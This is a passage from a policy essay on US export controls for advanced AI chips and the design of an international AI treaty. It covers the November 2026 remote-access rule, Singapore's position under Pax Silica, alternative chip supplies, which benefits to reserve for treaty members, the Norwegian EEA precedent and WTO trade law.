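The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the government released its text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

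Part of the rule covers renting. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Sellers now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A data centre in Norway could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering the rule, but not 800. Linked sites count as one, so the owner can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two buildings. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

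Another part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, one of which includes the Gulf states. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five newly listed countries if the required reports are filed, so an American company can install chips in Singapore without the licence that a Singaporean competitor would need.

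This rule treats buyers largely according to their nationality and location, so it is neither a membership rule nor a conduct rule. A Malaysian company with a perfect record still has to apply. But the rule also puts pressure on governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five.

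*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that governments in the region responded quickly. Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Malaysia was already checking whether imported chips had left the country again, and Indonesian officials had raided a local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, where they found unused server racks with the processors missing. Megaspeed denies reports that it channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The Malaysian checks and the Indonesian raid came before the rule, so the licences can't explain them, although fear of new restrictions might.

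### Singapore and Pax Silica

Singapore is a useful test of what joining an American-led group is worth. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Singapore was among the first to sign its declaration, which is a political statement, not a treaty. Signatories say they will protect sensitive technology and rely less on risky suppliers. In return they can take part in joint projects and investment, but they are not guaranteed a supply of chips. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported further American initiatives for the group in June.

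Singapore was on the list of five less than a year after signing Pax Silica. Buyers in most European and Latin American countries need no such licence, even in countries that never joined. In the formula for joining, *a* is an outsider's chip access as a share of a member's, and some of these outsiders have an *a* above 1 because their access is better than a member's. The term (1 − a)V is then negative, so a government that compared itself with those outsiders would see membership as harmful to its chip supply.

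That comparison is a little unfair to Pax Silica. The United States imposed the licence requirement because it thinks chips are being diverted through Singapore, and it would presumably have done so even if Singapore had not joined. So for Singapore *a* is closer to 1, meaning its signature made no visible difference to its chip access. Membership may still have given it investment, influence or a more sympathetic hearing in Washington. But other governments deciding whether to sign can now see that signing doesn't protect them from new controls.

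Singapore has since been negotiating what both sides call "trusted access". Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of American export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements, according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how chips in Singapore are used. He said he expected the effect on the country to be manageable because most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through it, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026).

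Wong said Singapore would make companies follow the law, but that it was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. This is close to the position of a compliant outsider, which accepts inspection of its own chips but does not take on a member's duty to act against others.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) describes the talks as still under way, and neither government had announced what the standard would require. If the talks produce published terms that any country can meet, the United States will have something much closer to a conduct rule than a private arrangement for Singapore, which would look more like the Gulf deals.

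### Chips from other sources

A government will accept conditions like these only if it can't do nearly as well without them. As before, W is what chips from other sources are worth to it. Both states in the earlier example also value their freedom from future rules at 5, so refusing every offer is worth W plus 5 to each. Complying as an outsider with full access is worth 35 to State 2, so it would refuse safeguards if W were more than 30. Joining is worth 50 to State 1, so it would refuse to join if W were more than 45, even if outsider status weren't available.

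China is the most likely alternative supplier. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Huawei's main chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about four-fifths of an H100's speed according to its specifications, so 200,000 would have matched about 160,000 H100s, enough for three of the 50,000-chip data centres in the first example. Huawei reportedly aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, enough for nine or ten such data centres.

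Those figures are an official's estimate and a company's target, not counts of chips delivered, and both are more than a year old. Huawei's newer chips don't obviously close the gap. It announced the Ascend 950 for release in 2026 with about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, and Nvidia had already moved on to chips much faster than the H100. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting thousands of chips into one system, but this uses more electricity.

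For now, Chinese companies would probably buy nearly all the chips Huawei can make. But Beijing could still supply 20,000 to a government it wanted as a friend without hurting its own companies much, and that might be enough for a country with modest plans. It could not do this for dozens of countries at once.

Smuggling may be a larger source of chips than Chinese exports. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, $7.5 billion would have bought about 240,000 H100s at 2025 prices, more than Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire output that year. The real number could be much lower, because server prices include more than chips. Smuggled chips are less useful to a government than to a company, because a national data centre is hard to hide and the sellers could cut off support.

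Some countries may also need fewer chips than they once did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls have become less effective because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at low cost despite American controls. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. More efficient training also makes each additional chip more productive, and demand for chips has kept growing as models have become more efficient. So being denied chips probably still hurts most countries a good deal, though less than the suppliers' market share would suggest.

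### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

China's role as an alternative supplier would change completely if it joined an AI agreement and applied the same terms to its own exports. As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments are not discussing anything like that. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the talks when it proposed the system in September. In the dialogue that followed, the two governments are also meant to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

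The November chip rule took effect on the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from Singapore's public broadcaster CNA, expected the new curbs to test the improved relationship.

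American practice would be hard to turn into a treaty because the rules exist largely to stop China from getting computing power. If both countries joined a treaty whose members sell chips to each other, the United States would have to give up that aim or at least limit it. The January 2026 rule shows that Washington will sell China some chips when it chooses to, but promising to keep selling them would be a much bigger step.

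### Access that may not last

The United States changed the terms of Singapore's access to chips three times in under two years. The Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to Singapore in January 2025, the Trump administration dropped the cap in May, and the licence requirement followed in November 2026. Chatham House had already called American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" in April 2026 and warned that partners could not plan around it. It advised them to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control.

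Some of this change is unavoidable, because sellers have to be able to tighten a country's terms if they discover that chips are being diverted through it. But a new administration removed the cap because it disagreed with the old one, and nothing Singapore did could have prevented or earned that. A government can't put much value on access that the next rule may remove, even if today's terms are generous.

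To add this effect to the earlier example, suppose a government multiplies the value of its chips by the chance that its access will last. Under a strict membership rule, joining is worth 50 to State 1 if access is certain, and refusing is worth 5. If State 1 thinks its access has only a 50 percent chance of lasting, joining is worth nothing, so it refuses. It joins only if it believes the chance is above 55 percent.

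Suppose outsiders can buy the same chips as members, but State 1 and State 2 think an outsider's access has an 80 percent chance of lasting.

| Chance that a member's access lasts | State 1: join | State 1: comply from outside | State 2: comply from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| 80% | 30 | 40 | 15 |

State 2 accepts safeguards in both rows because refusing is worth only 5. State 1 joins only in the first row. More reliable access for members therefore has the same effect as selling outsiders 20 percent fewer chips, without a cap. This works only if governments believe the treaty makes access more reliable.

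A treaty could plausibly do that. The November rule came into force three days after its release, while the MIRI draft requires a party to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. A seller bound by such a clause could still refuse a particular sale, so members would also need a promise about supply and some way to challenge a refusal. But that promise would depend heavily on the United States, which could leave the treaty or cite national security to justify stopping deliveries. After the past two years, many governments would want to see the United States honour such a promise for a while before they gave up much in return.

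## Which benefits to keep for full members

A promise to keep supplying chips after a change of government would be a good benefit to reserve for members, but sellers might need years to show that they would honor it. Until then, if compliant outsiders can also buy chips, states need other reasons to join. Negotiators could offer many benefits, from a vote on the rules to a share of AI companies' profits, but some would attract members much better than others.

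### Four tests

A benefit is worth reserving for members if it meets four conditions:

- Members can stop outsiders from enjoying it.
- The states that members most want to attract value it.
- Withholding it does not push outsiders towards unmonitored chips.
- Members can take it back from a state that leaves.

For example, the safety that comes from members' restraint fails the first condition because outsiders enjoy it too. The last condition is meant to stop a state from joining, collecting the benefit and then withdrawing.

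This table gives a rough verdict on eight candidates.

| Benefit | Can members exclude outsiders? | Who would value it most? | Would withholding it push outsiders to unmonitored chips? | Can members take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on training limits | Yes | Governments that distrust the founders | No | Yes |
| Chip-making equipment | Yes, while suppliers cooperate | A few industrial countries | Not much, if they can buy chips | Slowly |
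| Larger or earlier chip allocations | Yes, with resale checks | Most buyers | Yes, if the gap is large | Slowly |
| Frontier models | Only unreleased ones | Countries with good internet access | Possibly | Only if members host them |
| Money and technical help | Yes | Poorer countries | No | Future payments only |
| Selling AI services to members | Mostly | Countries with large AI industries | Unlikely | Yes |
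| Security assurances | Yes | Exposed states without strong allies | Some would | Yes |
| A place in inspections | Yes | States that fear a rival's AI | Unlikely | Yes, but not what inspectors learned |

### A vote on training limits

A vote passes three of the tests easily. The doubt is whether a government would accept heavier duties to get one.

Governments have good reason to care about the limits, because whoever sets them decides whether the rules cover university laboratories or only large companies. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulating training runs that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. At the speeds used earlier, 16 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in about 18 hours and the highest in about 20 years.

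But one vote among many has little influence. Suppose 15 governments decide by majority, and each is equally likely to vote either way. One government's vote changes the result only when the other 14 split evenly, which happens 21 percent of the time. With 101 governments, the figure is 8 percent.

The MIRI draft doesn't give most members a vote. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but they want few parties to have to approve a change so that the agreement can respond quickly. Giving every member a vote would slow its response.

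### Norway and Iceland without a vote

The European Economic Area (EEA) is a long-running test of how much states will give up to gain a vote. It extends the European Union's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of the EU's law without voting on it. The agreement took effect in 1994 and covers the movement of goods, people, services and capital, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief history about the EEA*. Farming and fisheries policy stayed largely outside it.

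Austria, Finland and Sweden had the same access in 1994, and all three joined the EU in 1995. Norwegians voted against joining in November 1994, by 52.2 percent to 47.8.

In Norwegian SciTech News' *Norway is the EU's most integrated non-EU country* (2019), the historian Lise Rye calls the EEA agreement an important reason Norway voted against joining the EU. For three decades, supporters of membership had mainly argued that Norway needed it to secure access to the European market. By the time of the vote, Norway already had that access. Critics of conditional chip access fear that outsiders who can already get chips will likewise have less reason to join an AI agreement.

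But Norwegians had also rejected membership in 1972, when there was no EEA, with 53.5 percent voting No. Pettersen, Jenssen and Listhaug (1996), in *The 1994 EU Referendum in Norway*, compared the two votes and found nearly the same geographical pattern, with the strongest opposition in the north and among people working in farming and fishing. In their survey, No voters most often gave national independence and democracy as their reasons. This suggests that many of them would have voted No even without the EEA.

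The similar results don't quite settle whether the EEA reduced support for joining, because Norway had changed in ways that should have helped the Yes side. The share of people working in farming and fishing had halved, from 12 to 6 percent, and the country had become more urban and better educated. The EEA may have cancelled out some of that advantage, but the growth of the public sector, whose employees were more likely to vote No, may have done so too. The No side won by 4.4 percentage points, so the EEA could have decided the outcome by moving just over 2 percent of voters from Yes to No.

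The three countries that joined had other reasons. Most of the governments in the EEA talks already planned to join the EU, according to Rye, and Pettersen and colleagues suggest that the end of the Cold War made membership easier for Finland and Sweden. The non-EU governments cared enough about having a say to ask for one in the EEA talks, but they accepted the agreement without it.

Eriksen (2014), in *Norway’s rejection of EU membership has given the country less self-determination*, argues that Norway is now in practice part of the EU, but without influence. Most Norwegians seem content with that. Around the 25th anniversary of the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, Science Norway reported a survey in which seven in ten called the agreement good for the country. The negotiators had expected the EEA to be a temporary step before membership, which is partly why the EU offered such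 generous terms.

Iceland made a similar choice in August 2026, when voters rejected a proposal to resume EU membership talks by 52.8 percent to 47.2. Opponents campaigned on fishing and on the single-market benefits Iceland already had, according to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026). They also argued that Iceland would have little voice in the large European Parliament, so a vote there had little appeal for them. Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir said her government would not pursue talks during its term, according to 蔺's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026).

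Experience with the EEA suggests that a vote alone won't persuade a state to join an AI agreement if the state already has the access it wants and dislikes the remaining duties. Withholding the vote also seems to do little harm, since Norway and Iceland have followed EU market rules for three decades without one. It therefore makes sense to reserve votes for full members, as long as negotiators don't rely on them alone to attract states.

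### Chip-making equipment

The MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales from one party to another, but not for sales of the machines that make chips. Chips are useful to a country for a few years, while a factory can keep supplying new ones for many more. The drafters particularly worry that a country could join, build up its own chip supply chain and then withdraw.

In the earlier example, an outsider with 100,000 chips that each lasted five years had 60,000 left two years after sellers cut it off. If it also had a factory making 20,000 comparable chips a year, it would still have 100,000. The draft requires a state that leaves to give up its factory, but a state that left to build dangerous AI might refuse. Members could then stop supplying spare parts and engineers, which would probably hurt production well before the machines wore out.

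So members have good reason to keep equipment from outsiders but shouldn't use it as a general reward for joining. Few states could use the equipment anyway. Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that making advanced chips takes enormous capital and expertise, and may be viable only in places that already do some advanced manufacturing. They consider chip packaging and data-centre construction more realistic for developing countries. A member that left with a packaging plant would still need someone else to make the chips.

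Refusing to sell an outsider chipmaking equipment could drive it to develop its own, but this is much less likely if it can buy finished chips. The Montreal Protocol's parties used similar reasoning. According to the OECD study, they let rich members produce up to 15 percent above their limits to supply developing countries, partly so that those countries wouldn't build new factories.

### Larger or earlier chip allocations

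Most governments that want chips would also value getting more of them, or getting them sooner. But of the benefits that could be kept for full members, this one is the most likely to make outsiders refuse inspections. In the invented example, State 2, which never joins, accepts safeguards only if it gets more than 70 percent of a member's access.

A delay could be easier to run than a cap. If each year's chips are 30 percent faster than the previous year's, an outsider that always buys last year's model, in the same numbers as a member, has about 77 percent of the member's computing power. With a six-month delay, it has about 88 percent. If value is proportional to computing power, both figures are within the 70 to 90 percent range in which State 1 joined and State 2 accepted inspections. But with either delay, State 2 would no longer accept inspections if another supplier made it a good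 enough offer.

Members could instead reserve a discount on rented computing for themselves. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can adjust or withdraw rented computing as needed, which makes it easier to take back than chips. Outsiders could rent the same computing at full price, so they would have little extra reason to look for unmonitored chips.

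### Access to frontier models

Several proposals would let states share in advanced AI without building it themselves. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, describes a joint project that would distribute its benefits fairly among member states. Ho and colleagues discuss a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves poorly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and partly for that reason proposes a development project run by the United States and its allies.

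A share in such a project could be worth a lot to a country that could never afford one alone. But members could reserve only models that nobody has released. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, and developers can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing schemes may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. Cutting outsiders off from services they already use would make the benefit exclusive, but also give them a reason to train their own models.

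The treaty's limits on training also affect what members can share. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a new model using more than 10²⁴ operations, so members would mostly share existing systems. If a treaty allowed supervised frontier development, members would have more to share, but they would also have to protect the models they built. They should keep these models in their own data centres and let others use them over the internet, so that they can end a departing state's access.

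Sharing can also make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, and a follower that would have given up competes instead. Sharing a finished medical system carries much less of this risk than sharing a training method.

Some systems are better shared with everyone. Software that finds security flaws before attackers do, or detects an outbreak early, also protects members when outsiders use it. Dennis and colleagues compare this to how the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space.

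### Money, help and markets

Money is easy to withhold from outsiders, and withholding it doesn't affect their chip supply. It also has the best record of any benefit reserved for members, because of the Multilateral Fund. An AI agreement could raise the money from taxes or company profits. Clare and colleagues mention a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

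MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies, and suggests that wealthier members share it. The founders could also do most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs the most. This would make membership less of a burden, which would affect a government's decision to join in the same way as adding a benefit.

Cash could also be more useful than free computing in some countries. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so a government there might prefer help with power lines and internet cables. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could leave out billions of people.

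Grants that attract buyers of large data centres would be expensive. Paying a fifth of the price of 50,000 H100s would cost about $320 million at 2025 prices. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund's second budget, which covered every eligible country for three years, was $510 million before adjusting for inflation. Members could raise some of the money by charging outsiders more for chips, as Nordhaus's climate club raises money from tariffs. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the US government would need another legal form for the charge.

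Members can stop future payments to a state that leaves, but they can't recover training they have already given. Some of that training may not benefit the recipient country, because the people trained may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

A rich country with a large AI industry wouldn't join for grants, but it might join to keep its customers in member countries. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, whose companies could otherwise undercut competitors that follow the treaty's rules. If members applied this ban to compliant outsiders too, a country like State 2 would have to choose between its freedom to do research the treaty prohibits and its AI sales to members.

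Market access also addresses free-riding more directly than money does, because members' companies would no longer lose domestic customers to foreign competitors doing research that those companies have given up. However, the ban would be much weaker if the largest markets stayed outside the agreement, and it might provoke retaliation.

### Security and inspections

Scher and colleagues mention security as a benefit that could encourage states to take part. Members could promise to defend one another against attack, which would matter most to exposed states without strong allies. President Trump's threats towards Greenland led some Icelandic voters to favour EU membership for protection, although Iceland already belonged to NATO. Such a promise would be hard to include in an AI agreement, because the United States and China would have to make it together, and they could hardly agree on one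 that covered Taiwan.

Members should promise compliant outsiders, as well as each other, that they won't attack data centres that have passed inspection. The MIRI draft allows attacks on dangerous AI projects as a last resort, and members would learn from inspections exactly where an outsider's chips are. A government that feared an attack might hide its chips rather than let them be inspected.

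A role in inspections would appeal to a state that worries about its neighbour's AI. Members could send inspectors, read the full reports and ask for inspections of suspicious sites. A state could lose these rights when it left, but its former inspectors would still know how the system worked and where it was weak. Founders could reduce that risk by sharing the most sensitive methods with only a few states, while still sharing results widely. Outsiders wouldn't need a role in inspecting others, but they might be more willing to admit inspectors if they could refuse individual ones, such as those from a hostile country.

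### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules don't govern who votes on AI limits or who receives grants, so an AI agreement can reserve those benefits for its members. But the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade covers sales of chips and chip-making equipment, because they are goods. A government that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to like goods bound for every other WTO member. The trade agreement also prohibits most export bans and quotas, and those it allows must generally treat all destinations alike.

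Suppose Norway joins an AI agreement and Iceland only accepts its safeguards. If the seller's government licenses chips for Norway but refuses to license the same chips for Iceland, it appears to break trade rules against discriminating between countries. The text of those rules strongly supports this objection, so the government would need an exception.

One set of exceptions covers aims such as protecting human life and conserving natural resources, but governments may not use them to discriminate unjustifiably between countries where conditions are the same. In the leading case, US-Shrimp, the United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles in essentially the way it did, which in practice meant fitting nets with an escape hatch. It refused even shrimp caught with the right nets if the country had no certificate. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the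 aim of the ban but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly.

The United States then began to accept programmes comparable in effect to its own. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body sided with the United States. It ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but didn't have to reach an agreement before it could restrict imports.

These rulings favour an outsider whose safeguards work as well as a member's. That outsider has a fairly strong case if members do little beyond following the same safeguards. Its case is much weaker under a treaty like the MIRI draft, where members could reply that an outsider without a research ban doesn't offer comparable protection. The rulings also concerned an import ban for conservation, so a panel might not apply them in the same way to chip exports.

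A separate exception lets governments do what they consider necessary for their essential security. It covers goods supplied to armed forces, even indirectly, and measures taken during war or another international emergency. Chips with military uses could qualify, particularly if the buyer were a rival. The argument is less convincing for a friendly, inspected outsider, because the seller would have to explain why the same chips would be safe if the buyer signed a treaty.

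The United States says that each government judges its own security needs, but WTO panels have not fully accepted this. In 2019 a panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so those rulings did not take effect. In practice, a large chip seller could probably invoke security with little legal consequence.

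Members that wanted a stronger legal basis could ask the United Nations Security Council to require the controls, since trade rules make an exception for duties under the UN Charter to keep the peace. The United States and China can each veto such a requirement, so both would have to agree to it, as they would also have to do to found a treaty like the MIRI draft.

### Three positions

**Strict reservation** means that only members get chips. The best argument for it is that chips are the one benefit nearly every government wants, and a government that joins to get them also accepts the research ban and the duty to act against violators. Supporters can add that unmonitored chips wear out or become obsolete, so the danger from states that refuse to join should shrink if nobody else supplies them. The main drawback is that those states have no inspectors in the meantime, and the ones with the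 most chips or their own supplier may be the most dangerous.

Under **equal treatment**, access to chips depends only on conduct. The best argument for it is that an inspected data centre is no more dangerous because its government hasn't signed a treaty. It is also fair to Taiwan, and it limits the risk, raised by Dennis and colleagues, that powerful states will use AI benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Its main drawback is that members limit their research for everyone's benefit while outsiders get the same chips without doing so. Companies and voters in member states may eventually question whether to stay in the agreement.

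**The middle course** is to sell chips to outsiders on conditions and reserve other benefits for members. The best argument for it is that chips can give outsiders a reason to adopt safeguards, while the reserved benefits give them a reason to take on the extra duties of membership. Tying AI benefits to cooperation is a common idea, but proposals don't always separate these two purposes. Dennis and colleagues, for instance, describe benefits as conditional on participation in one place and on compliance with safety protocols in another.

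The invented states from earlier show what each position might achieve. State 3 is like State 1 except that it finds membership more costly.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips for outsiders | Joins | Refuses both | Joins |
| Full chip access for outsiders, reserved benefits worth 10 | Complies from outside | Complies from outside | Complies from outside |
| Full chip access for outsiders, reserved benefits worth 45 | Joins | Complies from outside | Joins |
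| 80 percent chip access for outsiders, reserved benefits worth 25 | Joins | Complies from outside | Joins |

The last two rows give the best results, but someone has to provide the benefits. With full chip access for outsiders, State 3 joins only if the benefits reserved for members are worth more than 40 to it, which is over 40 percent of what it gains from a member's chips. Most governments are unlikely to value a vote and a role in inspections that highly, so the founders would have to add money or market access. This is the main drawback of the middle course, and the founders would have to keep providing these benefits, because otherwise a member could leave and buy the same chips as a compliant outsider.
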